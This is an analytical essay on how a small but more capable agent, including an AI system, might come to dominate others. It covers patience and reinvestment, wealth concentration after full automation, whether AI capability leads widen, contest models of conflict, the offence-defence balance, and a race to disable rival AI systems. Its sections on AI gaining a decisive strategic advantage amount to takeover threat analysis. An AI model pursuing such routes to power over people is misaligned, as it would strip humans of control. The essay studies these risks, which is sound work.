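The model is a simplification in which a fixed number of households live forever, foresee all future prices, earn the same return, pay no taxes and never become more or less patient. Becker's result also does not show that an economy will reach the steady state. Mitra and Sorger (2013) prove in *On Ramsey's conjecture* that it will if time is continuous, and that the most patient household owns everything after some finite time. In models that divide time into periods, other economists have found cases in which the economy cycles or behaves chaotically, and even one in which the most patient household repeatedly runs out of capital. Because the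 result depends on whether the model divides time into periods, it is not a safe basis for forecasting who will own the world's capital.

In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin add newcomers who arrive without wealth and whom the existing agents do not take into account. The most patient agents may still end up with everything, but less patient agents can instead also own capital in the long run.

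A household that owns all the capital still receives only part of the income, because production also needs other households' work. Suppose 100 households earn equal wages, and 30% of income goes to the owners of capital. If one household owns all the capital, it receives that 30% plus 0.7% in wages, or 30.7% in all. The other 99 households receive the remaining 69.3%.

### Spending once or spending every year

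In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano considers an AI that invests everything while humans invest a tenth of what they have. If the AI starts with 1 unit and humans with 99, humans are left with 9.9 units and the AI's share rises to about 9%. It stays there only if humans leave their 9.9 units to grow as fast as the AI's 1 unit. If the next generation instead spends nine tenths of what it inherits, the AI's share rises to about 50%, and if a third generation does the same, to about 91%.

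An AI with no better ideas than anyone else can come to own as much as the human majority by reinvesting more of its returns, even if the humans never spend their original wealth. Suppose everyone earns 5% a year, the AI reinvests all of its return, and humans reinvest a tenth of theirs. The AI's wealth then grows by 5% a year and the humans' by 0.5%, so the AI goes from 1% of total wealth to half in about 105 years.

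Christiano and Wei Dai disagree about whether the advantage is one-time. The answer depends largely on whether the majority can set resources aside and keep its successors from spending them. A trust or a constitution might do that, though each generation would have reasons to undo it. Some spending, such as on research or children's education, also increases long-run influence, so counting all of a society's consumption as lost influence would exaggerate the AI's lead.

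### Capital after full automation

In the 100-household example, wages protected most people's income. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, published on 29 December 2025, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discuss what happens when machines can do all the work. They start from Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. A third hammer adds little when a worker has two hands, so as capital accumulates, interest rates fall and wages rise. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been a good substitute for labour, at least in the United States.

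They argue that full automation would remove this correction because robots would stay useful even as they multiplied. Returns would then no longer fall in the way that limited accumulation in Becker's model. According to Hayashi, the standard saving model implies that if the interest rate stays constant, some households' wealth shrinks towards nothing, or towards the level needed for subsistence, while the others' grows without limit.

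The starting point would already be unequal. Trammell and Patel report that in 2023 the richest 1% of American households owned 54% of publicly traded shares and the poorest half owned 1%. They suggest that even if everyone had the same taxes, saving rates and returns, and nobody suffered a shock, income inequality might settle at a Gini coefficient of about 0.95. The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. The highest recorded for a country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Differences in saving and returns would push inequality higher still.

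Trammell and Patel give suggestive evidence that large investors earn higher returns than small ones. America's largest university endowments earned more than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010, which Piketty attributes to better managers and a wider choice of investments. Private firms, which are mostly closed to small investors, grew from 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 to 19% today. This evidence doesn't establish how large that gap would be in an automated economy, and they accept that AI might narrow it by making it easier to pool small savings.

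Trammell and Patel expect foresight to matter much less once AI systems make the investments, because everyone with the same budget will be able to buy the same advice. Some investors might keep an edge for a while from private knowledge, but its value would probably fade. Control of the future would then go to those who start out richest, save the most, take roughly the optimal amount of risk under the Kelly rule, and can commit themselves and their heirs to carrying on. An agent with 1% of resources would therefore have much better prospects if its advantage were patience rather than skill. Trammell and Patel advise people who start behind to take unusually large risks, although they will probably go bust.

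Inheritance would become more important because, without wages, a family that spent its fortune could almost never rebuild it. People who built fortunes would want trusts that prevent their heirs from spending quickly. American law makes foundations spend at least 5% of their assets each year, but that would barely slow their growth if returns were many times higher. A minimum spending rule for individuals could keep the biggest savers' wealth from outgrowing everyone else's. Trammell and Patel discuss such a rule alongside their main proposal, a steeply progressive global tax on capital. They consider large inheritances a good target because people seem to care less about what they leave behind than about their own consumption, so taxing inheritances should reduce saving by less than taxing other capital.

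Taxes also have limits. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel say that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally, would not discourage saving, but that capital would still end up completely concentrated if larger investors earned higher returns. Capital can also move to countries with lower taxes. If a country raises its tax and all new investment goes elsewhere, the lower-tax country has twice as much capital after around a decade at a 5% return, but within a year at a 100% return. In Carroll and Young's (2018) model, a tax on capital income that is returned to households reduces inequality, but only because it lowers capitalists' incomes more than it lowers workers' incomes.

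The essay drew criticism within days. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) disputes both that labour's share of income will go to zero and that a global capital tax is essentially the only remedy. He also found it hard to follow an argument that mixes automation, depreciation, unequal returns and the question of who really pays a tax. Trammell and Patel have since clarified that "full automation" means labour is no longer *necessary*, and that people might still work, perhaps for very high wages. They also concede that taxing consumption could equalise incomes after tax.

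The claim about labour's share was open to doubt before the essay appeared. Bond and Kremens (2024), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, derive a condition that determines whether all income flows to the owners of capital as machines take over every task, so full automation alone does not guarantee that outcome. If it does happen, Bond and Kremens favour a tax-funded basic income.

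In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that economic arguments about AI often rest on unstated assumptions, some of them false or even absurd. The most important may be that people will still own the capital. One commenter, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, a work on how humans could lose influence to AI, argued that AI systems will probably own most of it. The commenter's reasons were that rapid change creates new kinds of capital, people cannot buy a share of everything, and AI systems will have better information about what is worth buying.

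Foresight matters again if AI systems invest for themselves and people cannot buy equally good advice. The gap in predictions then persists, and the AI systems have the better survival index unless people are patient enough to make up the difference. To gain control this way legally, the AI systems would need either the right to own property or human owners who leave every decision to them.

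## Whether a lead in ability widens or closes

In the betting example, the better predictor keeps the same edge in every round. In reality, agents can improve their abilities through research, training, hiring and better tools, so the gap between them can grow or shrink as they compete. It can grow when leaders use their ability to gain more, as when an AI company uses its newest model to help build the next one. Followers can narrow the gap by imitating, buying or stealing what leaders have developed, or by using work that leaders publish for free.

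### From a lag in months to a lead in ability

Researchers usually report the gap between AI developers in months, but the 1% case needs a ratio. If the leader's capability doubles every T months, it reaches C × 2^(t/T) after t months. A follower L months behind has the capability that the leader had L months ago, or C × 2^((t−L)/T). Dividing the first by the second gives

leader's capability ÷ follower's capability = 2^(L/T)

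If a follower stays four months behind the leader, the leader is twice as capable when capability doubles every four months, and 16 times as capable when it doubles every month. To keep the ratio at 2 in the second case, the follower would have to cut its lag to one month.

The table applies a four-month lag to the crude formula in which influence equals resources times ability. In it, everyone except the leader has the follower's ability.

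| Capability doubles every | Leader's multiple | Leader's influence with 1% of resources | Leader's influence with 10% of resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.4 | 1.4% | 14% |
| 4 months | 2 | 2.0% | 18% |
| 2 months | 4 | 3.9% | 31% |
| 1 month | 16 | 14% | 64% |
| 2 weeks (half a month) | 256 | 72% | 97% |

An agent with 1% of the resources has to be about 6.6 doublings ahead in capability to get half the influence. That is a lead of more than two years if capability doubles every four months, but less than seven months if it doubles every month.

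How meaningful these multiples are depends on which measure is doubling. The Decoder reports a study by Lyptus Research that measured AI hacking ability by the length of task a model can complete, in human working time. That length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open-source models trail by about 5.7 months, so the leading models can do tasks about twice as long. No one knows whether that makes them twice as good at steering the future.

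The same study found that the length of tasks OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could complete rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours when the researchers let it process ten million tokens (chunks of text) instead of two million. Giving the model five times as many tokens therefore made more difference than the whole lag. A follower with more computing resources might make up for a weaker model this way, at least until the leader also uses more.

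### When ability helps to produce ability

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines when AI progress would keep accelerating without more researchers or chips. In its basic model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms faster. Past discoveries can also directly speed up later ones by giving researchers more to build on, or slow them down by using up the easy ideas.

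They measure the strength of each link as an *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Suppose a 1% improvement in algorithms raises capability by 0.5%, and 1% more capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.8%. This loop has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the direct effect of past discoveries adds another 0.4, the total is 0.8. Progress accelerates by itself only if the total is above 1. At exactly 1 the growth rate stays constant, and below 1 it falls.

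The same condition determines whether a lead widens or shrinks when developers don't copy each other. Suppose two developers have the same staff and chips, but the leader's algorithms are twice as efficient. With a total of 0.8, the leader's growth rate is 2^(−0.2), or about 0.87, times the follower's, so the ratio between them shrinks. With a total of 1.1, the leader's growth rate is about 7% higher than the follower's, so the ratio widens. The lag in months stays the same in both cases, because the follower follows the same path later.

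Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate how close AI progress is to sustaining its own acceleration, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. This would happen if each extra point raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, they estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Epoch AI, which produces the index, finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a gain of 9% per point multiplies research productivity by 3.3 over a year, and a gain of 15% multiplies it by 7.1.

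On this estimate, feedback is too weak to increase the ratio of the leader's ability to its followers', even if the followers copy nothing, although Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is getting stronger. The estimate could easily be wrong. Two of these researchers, writing for the research nonprofit METR (2026), call it "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

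Even if the total passed 1, it could later fall back below it. Suppose training an AI requires two processes, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. If each process uses 1 unit of compute at first, making the improvable one 100 times more efficient cuts total compute from 2 units to 1.01. Overall efficiency has not quite doubled, and further improvements to that process can save at most another 0.01 units. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) addresses a related worry, that AI agents are making only the easiest improvements. Early speed-ups would then exaggerate how much the agents can add later.

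AI companies' own reports suggest fast change but do not give the elasticity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a shift from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to using agents that write and edit whole files. In a September 2026 post, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. The ratings also measure who leads the work, and a company could hand a quarter of its research to AI without making discoveries much faster.

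### Could one developer pull away from everyone?

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage. He compares the lag between projects with the length of the *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts a week and the second project is four months behind, the leader finishes before its rival starts. The leader could then stop the others from catching up and make its brief lead permanent. If the takeoff lasts for decades, many projects go through it at the same time.

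For this argument to hold, takeoff must be fast, and the leader must also keep its methods secret, get enough chips and electricity, and turn its ability into the power to overrule others before they respond. The United States tested an atomic bomb in 1945, four years before the Soviet Union, and did not use those years to stop its rival from building one. A leader may therefore lose its lead without having tried to make it permanent.

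Hanson, who debated the question with Yudkowsky in 2008, expected progress to be much more widely shared. He thought improvements would come in many small pieces from many places, and that developers would trade and copy them much as firms do in the rest of the economy.

Copying can take much less computing than discovery. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and 90% for experiments. A follower that learns which experiments worked may be able to skip many of the others. It can also train its model on the outputs of the leader's model, a technique called *distillation*.

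The record fits this picture fairly well. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, a freely downloadable model, Llama-3-405B, took more than a year to match GPT-4's capability. OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before answering, in September 2024. The first really capable downloadable reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, appeared only four months later.

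Followers also keep up through their own skill, not just by copying. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says the simplest explanation for how the Chinese company Z.ai keeps up with the American leaders is that it is very good at its work and has been developing its GLM models since 2021. If a leader hid its methods, it would slow a company like Z.ai less than it would slow a company that could only imitate.

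Sharing can also make progress accelerate while the lead closes, so faster progress is not by itself evidence that a single developer is pulling ahead. Suppose each of two developers' discoveries feeds its own later research with a strength of 0.7 and its rival's with a strength of 0.4. Neither accelerates alone, because 0.7 is below 1, but together they reach 1.1, which is above it. If the leader's algorithms are twice as efficient, the leader now grows about 38% more slowly than the follower, because the follower gains more from the exchange. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that progress can speed up even when each improvement takes more work, because more people contribute and shared results save them from repeating one another's work.

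Specialisation also limits a leader. A company with the best algorithms still depends on others for chips, power and data, and those suppliers can raise their prices or sell to its rivals. Its lead may be narrow, too. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI rapidly gets better at tasks with easily checked answers, such as optimising code, but improves much less at the broader work that matters to the economy. A developer could pull far ahead in AI research without getting as far ahead in diplomacy or manufacturing.

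Bostrom's side can reply that a capable enough AI would eventually replace the outside suppliers and learn the missing skills. That is possible, but it would have to replace the suppliers before rivals caught up, and factories take time to build. The evidence for diffusion comes from years when AI did little of the research, so it is a weaker guide to what would happen once the feedback became strong enough to widen a lead.

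### How far behind the followers are

The best measurements compare *closed* models, which stay under their developers' control, with *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, up from three in its October 2025 analysis.

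This test is lenient because it counts an open model as having caught up if the model beats the older leader in at least 5% of statistical resamples of the benchmark scores. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months. The average gap of 8 points equals nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year, so the six-month figure seems more accurate.

The leading closed developers were much closer together. In the same data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark 155.1, with heavily overlapping uncertainty ranges. These small gaps matter more for a decisive strategic advantage than the gap to the best open model in the data, Kimi K2.6, at 151.6, because a leader also has to pull ahead of its nearest rivals.

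In hacking alone, open models lagged closed ones by four to seven months in July 2026, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. AISI also gave each model ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier.

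AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in 2025, so the gap had narrowed. But the simulated networks had no active defenders, and the researchers could not always tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it failed to sustain a long plan. They also warned that open models may not repeat the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026.

Other measurements of how far open models lag behind closed ones give a similar range. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared GLM-5.2 with closed models with known release dates. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, fitted trends to the length of tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch's hacking index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight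 models* lists a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) looked up when a public closed model first reached the best open model's score on a general index.

| Source | Date in 2026 | Ability tested | Lag of the best open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI | July | General | About 6 months |
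| CAISI | July | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI | July | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla's fit | September | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | September | Visual reasoning | About 7 months |
| Barry | October | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December | General | 93 days |

The last figure depends heavily on the day it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, only because 29 days had passed. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, and then drops.

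Extrapolating from such data is risky. In Mozilla's fit, open models double their task length every 3.9 months and closed ones every 5.5, which would close the gap in about 11 months if both rates held. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended a similar trend in June and projected that the gap on one general index would vanish on 3 December 2026. He did not take the date very seriously, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months. On that day, Raschka found the 93-day lag on a different index from the same company.

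Someone who can download a model may not have the hardware to run it. Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes and that Mozilla's recommended setup uses at least 64 specialised chips. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best one for a single graphics chip scored 23 points below it. The spread of downloadable models therefore helps states and companies much more than people with a laptop.

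Open models can be very cheap for those with the hardware. AISI estimated that, at list prices, one long hacking run costs about $85 with the closed Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A follower can buy about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run, but repetition helps only if the weaker model sometimes succeeds. DeepSeek V4-Pro also got less far than GLM-5.2 in the simulated network attack.

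### Leads held in private

All of these figures use models that outsiders can test, so they miss any model that a company uses only internally. The lag between the models that developers actually have is

private lag = public lag + leader's release delay − follower's release delay

If the public lag is four months, and the leader waits three months before releasing a model while the follower waits one, the private lag is six months. With capability doubling every four months, the leader's real advantage is a factor of 2.8 instead of 2. With monthly doubling, it is 64 instead of 16.

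There are some signs of such delays but little good data. OpenAI's median spending on AI per researcher rose from roughly $150 a day in July 2026 to about $600 in late August. Willison (2026), a software developer, guesses that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that some American companies are slowing releases because of security risks while Chinese companies press on. This would make the gap between released models look smaller without narrowing the gap between the models companies have internally.

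When a company keeps a model private, competitors lose some ways to catch up, because they cannot buy access to it or train on its answers. The company can still use the model to design the next one. If AI became good enough at research, keeping the best model private might be worth more to the company than selling it. The company's real lead could then grow while the lag measured between released models shrank.

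Epoch gives another reason its figure may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public tests. There is also some error in the other direction, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models it tested.

Cunningham and colleagues list data that companies could publish to help settle whether a lead widens or closes, including how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They found no public data on how much computing power companies use to run AI for their own research.

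## Conflict and the balance between attack and defence

A more able agent may try to take resources by force instead of earning them, and the others may try to take resources from it. Economists study such struggles with a simple formula that converts each side's strength into its chance of winning.

### How reliably the stronger side wins

The formula is called a *contest success function*. In its most common version, which goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock, side 1 beats side 2 with probability

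F₁^m ÷ (F₁^m + F₂^m)

F₁ and F₂ are the two sides' effective forces. The exponent m is the *decisiveness* of the conflict, or how strongly superior force raises the chance of winning. A side with twice its rival's force wins 59% of the time if m is 0.5, 67% if m is 1 and 89% if m is 3. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, points out that a side's chance of winning can also be read as its share of the prize, and that lawsuits, strikes and election campaigns are contests of the same kind.

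We can think of m as a measure of how little luck matters. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006) describes a derivation in which each side's performance is its force multiplied by a random error, and a higher m means smaller errors. If m is infinite, the stronger side always wins. *Anarchy* (Skaperdas, 2005) suggests that m was higher in the Thirty Years War, with its large armies and artillery, than among the feudal levies of medieval Europe.

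To apply this to the agent with 1% of the resources, suppose its effective force is its resources times its ability. If m is 1, this is the crude formula from the first section, and with an ability of 10 the agent wins about 9% of the time. If m is 2, it wins only about 1% of the time. The agent needs an ability of 99 for even odds, whatever m is.

These figures assume that the other 99% fight as a single side. Tullock's formula also covers contests with many sides, where each side's chance of winning is its F^m divided by the sum of F^m over all sides. Suppose the 99% consists of 99 separate agents, each with 1% of the resources and an ability of 1, and all 100 agents fight one another for a single prize.

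| Decisiveness (m) | Able agent's chance against one united rival | Able agent's chance against 99 separate rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24% | 3% |
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 1% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 91% |

High decisiveness helps whoever has the largest single force, which is the 99% if they unite and the able agent if they don't. When m is above 1, the able agent therefore gains a great deal from keeping its opponents divided.

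Tullock's formula depends only on the ratio between the forces, so two soldiers against one have the same chance as two million against one million. Hirshleifer's alternative depends on the difference between them:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(k(F₂ − F₁)))

Here k measures how much each extra unit of force matters. In this version, a side with no force still keeps something, because a victor rarely finds and seizes everything. Hirshleifer thinks the ratio version suits an open battlefield with full information, while the difference version suits conflicts with hiding places, poor information and tired victors.

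The choice of formula affects whether peace is possible. Under the ratio formula, two unarmed sides cannot stay unarmed, since the first to pick up a weapon raises its chance of winning from 50% to 100%. Under the difference formula, one more weapon changes the chance only slightly and may not be worth its cost. One side may also give up without a fight. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, k is 0.04, and two equally able sides value the prize at 400 and 100. The first spends about 66 on fighting and gets 93% of the prize. The second spends nothing and keeps 7%, because it would spend more on resisting than it could win back.

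### Why the weaker side may fight harder

Agents also decide how much of their resources to put into fighting. In *The Paradox of Power*, Hirshleifer (1991) argues that poorer sides often improve their position because they have good reason to spend a larger share of their resources on conflict. The richer side gains relative to the poorer one only if the decisiveness of conflict (how strongly relative fighting effort affects the outcome) is high enough.

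*The Paradox of Power* (Heley, 2022) sets out the equations behind this claim. Each side divides its resources between producing and fighting. Everything they produce goes into a common pool, which they divide using Tullock's formula.

In the simplest version, m is 1 and each unit of productive effort adds one unit to the pool. Suppose one side starts with 60 units and the other with 40. If each spends 25 units on fighting, neither can do better by changing its choice alone. That leaves 50 units in the pool, which they split equally despite their unequal start. The richer side has spent 42% of its resources on fighting and the poorer side 62.5%.

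If the split is 99:1, the poorer side puts its whole unit into fighting. The richer side's best reply is to spend 9 units on fighting, which gives it 90% of the remaining pool of 90, or 81 units. Spending 20 would raise its share to 95%, but the pool would shrink to 79 and it would get about 75. The poorer side gets the other 9 units, nine times what it started with. If the poorer side were ten times better at fighting, the richer side would spend 23 units and the poorer side would still get about 30% of the pool.

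Greater decisiveness (a higher m) reduces this gain. Without any advantage in ability, the poorer side gets 10% of the pool when m is 1, 3% when m is 2 and 1.4% when m is 3. Its share falls below its initial 1% only when m is above about 3.7.

This result depends mostly on the common pool. The richer side cannot secure what it produces, and it cannot disarm the poorer side before production starts. If it could do either, the poorer side would have much less to gain from fighting. The model therefore describes a band of raiders near a rich farming region better than it describes a small state next to a well-guarded border.

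Being good at production can even make an agent weaker in a conflict. Skaperdas describes two countries that choose between making guns and making butter, and then fight over all the butter. The country that is worse at making butter gives up less of it for each gun, so it makes more guns. The ratio of the two countries' guns is

guns₁ ÷ guns₂ = (productivity₂ ÷ productivity₁)^(1/(m+1))

When m is 1, a country that is a quarter as productive as its rival makes twice as many guns and wins two thirds of the time. Starting resources don't affect this, as long as both countries have enough to make their guns. Skaperdas compares the result with how peoples from Central Asia repeatedly conquered richer, settled states.

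In the same model, a country that is ten times better at both producing butter and fighting has no advantage in the conflict, because it gives up as much butter for each unit of effective force as its rival does. The advantage goes to the country that is better at fighting relative to producing butter. But Skaperdas warns against taking the model too literally, because more resources usually bring more power if countries dislike risk or produce different goods.

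### When repeated fighting ends in dominance

In these models the sides fight once, over what they have just produced. If the winners can use what they take in the next fight, winning once makes them more likely to win again. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls contests with m above 1 "rich-rewarding" and those with m below 1 "poor-rewarding". Suppose a side with 20% of all resources fights for everything. If m is 1, it has a 20% chance of winning, so on average it neither gains nor loses. Its chance is 33% if m is 0.5 and 6% if m is 2.

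Suppose the 1% agent again has an ability of 10 and fights a united rival repeatedly. After each fight, the two sides divide all resources according to Tullock's formula, then put everything into the next fight. The table gives the agent's share.

| Fights so far | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 24% | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 64% | 50% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 89% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
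| 10 | 91% | Almost 100% | 99.7% |

When m is 0.5, the able agent's share settles at 91%. When m is 1, it ends up with everything. When m is 2, the outcome depends on a small difference at the start. With an ability of 10 the agent takes over, but with an ability of 9 it would shrink to nothing, because it would start just below the point where it could grow.

If the two sides were equally able, they would move towards equal shares at m = 0.5, and the larger side would take everything at m = 2. Low decisiveness therefore protects an agent that starts out poor, but not one that is worse at fighting in every round. The example is harsh because nobody produces anything, rests or learns from the other side.

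In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) studied whether agents can coexist without an authority above them. In his model, they divide their effort between using the resources they hold and fighting over more. This arrangement lasts only if the decisiveness of conflict is low enough and everyone's income stays above the minimum they need to survive. Otherwise it may give way to a hierarchy or to a formless state he calls "amorphy".

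In Hirshleifer's model, the arrangement breaks down once m rises above 1. *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production* (Hausken 2006) instead treats each side as a group of individuals who each decide how much to fight. In this model, fighting and production can continue side by side even when m is above 1, although the balance becomes easier to upset as m rises. This is probably because members leave some of the fighting to one another, so a strong group doesn't press its advantage as hard as a single agent would. Hausken's model seems closer to real states and firms, and Hirshleifer's may be closer to a group of AI copies that share one goal.

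The outcome can also depend on how close the agents are in power at the start. *Power Consolidation in Groups* (Papazyan, 2025) models players who build up power, where each increase in speed takes more effort than the last. Three players of similar strength all have good reason to keep building, and outrunning the others would take too much effort for any of them. But if one player is already well ahead, the others have less reason to compete and catching up would take too much effort, so the leader becomes a dictator.

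### Measuring the offence-defence balance

Tullock's formula treats attackers and defenders alike. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a version that gives one side's force extra weight, for instance because that side is defending. Suppose a defender's force counts nine times as much as an attacker's, and m is 1. If the 1% agent, with an ability of 10, is attacked by the other 99%, it has a weighted force of 90 against their 99 and a 48% chance of holding out. If it attacks them, its force of 10 faces a weighted 891, and it has about a 1% chance of winning. With a little luck, an able agent in such a world could probably keep what it has, but it would be very unlikely to take over.

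In 1978, the political scientist Robert Jervis asked whether a state has to spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar another state spends on forces for attack. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann turned this into a ratio in 1998, defining the *offence-defence balance* as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the defender's forces. A balance of 3:1 favours defence because the attacker has to spend three times as much as the defender.

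The balance between attack and defence depends on the target and the attacker's aim, though people often talk as if each technology had a single balance. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance*, a 2026 essay from The Course Correct, gives the example of Countryland, which wants to seize half of mountainous Nationplace. The attack would cost three times as much as the defence, a balance of 3:1. Seizing all of Nationplace would have a balance of 1:1, because its small population could not defend the whole territory at once. Attacking the exposed coast of a third country, Stateground, would have a balance of 1:2.

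The balance also changes when the attacker and defender swap places. Nationplace has spent its military budget on attack and Countryland is easy to invade, so Nationplace's attack on Countryland has a balance of 1:6. Countryland is therefore at a disadvantage in both roles. Its disadvantage is twice as large in defence as in attack, so it has a reason to strike first if it expects a war.

Multiplying the two balances gives the *compound* balance, another idea from Glaser and Kaufmann. Here it is 3 × 1/6, or 1:2, which favours offence. If Countryland builds border walls that raise the 1/6 to 1, the compound balance becomes 3:1 and both countries have more reason to stay on the defensive.

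The walls could still make Countryland less safe. In the example, Stateground has secret biological weapons but has never used them for fear that the disease would spread back to its own people. Once the walls keep the disease inside Countryland, an attack becomes much safer for Stateground. If that pair's compound balance is now 1:50, the geometric mean of the two compound balances is about 1:4. According to the essay, nobody has settled how to combine balances across several conflicts, and a simple average would hide that one catastrophic attack may matter more than many failed ones.

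The 1% agent may face one balance between attack and defence when holding its own territory and a completely different one when trying to overpower everybody else. A decisive strategic advantage depends on the second balance.

### How the balance changes as both sides spend more

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who work on AI governance, asked in 2019 how the balance changes when both sides invest more in a conflict. In some cases, extra investment first helps the attacker and later the defender. *The Polarity Problem*, by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, illustrates this with computer security. If attacker and defender each have the resources to find one flaw in a program, they will probably find different ones, and the attacker gets in. If the defender can find and fix nearly all the flaws, the attacker will probably find nothing left to use.

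Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each have the same chance of finding any given flaw, independently of each other. The attacker succeeds if it finds at least one flaw that the defender has missed.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| 5% | 62% |
| 50% | 99.7% |
| 95% | 62% |
| 99% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 2% |

An AI tool that raises both sides' chance of finding each flaw in a program from 5% to 50% would help attackers, even though defenders have the same tool. An even better tool could make the same program very hard to attack. Defenders therefore have reason to adopt good tools quickly, but also to worry about the period before the better tool arrives.

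The example assumes that the number of flaws stays fixed and that defenders can fix whatever they find. But programmers keep writing new code, and many people are slow to install fixes. The result also may not apply outside computer security. For example, finding every possible disease is much harder than finding every flaw in a program, which is at least possible in principle.

Attackers can also choose among different methods. Suppose an attacker could take over through any one of five routes, such as hacking, disease or persuasion, and the defence of each route independently works 90% of the time. The chance that all five defences hold is only 59%. Adding layers of defence within a single route helps the defender. If attacks have to get through five independent layers, each of which stops half of the attacks that reach it, only about 3% succeed. A defender therefore has to cover every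 route, and layers help only if they don't all fail for the same reason.

### A race to attack before rivals can defend

The models so far compare forces at a single moment. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein instead ask whether the first very capable AI system could disable the second before it was ready to defend itself. In their model, the leader wins if

time to build an attack < lag + time to build a defence

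The *lag* is how much later the second system starts its rise to that level of capability. The condition leaves out how long this rise takes, because both systems have to go through it. The condition also favours the attacker, because the leader starts first and so wins even if attack and defence take equally long to prepare.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein calculate the leader's chance of winning by treating the lag, the time to build an attack and the time to build a defence as uncertain, with standard deviations of one to three days. With an average lag of 60 days, about 6 days to build an attack and about 3 to build a defence, the leader almost certainly wins. With an average lag of 15 days and about 30 days to build an attack, the leader wins only about 0.3% of the time.

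The open-weight models in the previous section trailed the leading closed models by several months, which would be dangerous if an attack took days to build. But the leading closed developers were much closer to one another, and any of them might be able to defend itself or the others in time.

The model leaves resources out, except where they shorten or lengthen one of the three times. An agent with 1% of the resources could therefore defeat agents with the other 99% if it had a long enough head start. That conclusion depends on the strong assumption that a successful attack disables its target permanently, while a finished defence blocks all future attacks. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein had hacking in mind. They think ordinary contest functions are a better guide to a conflict between AI systems and humanity, because it would look more like a conventional war.

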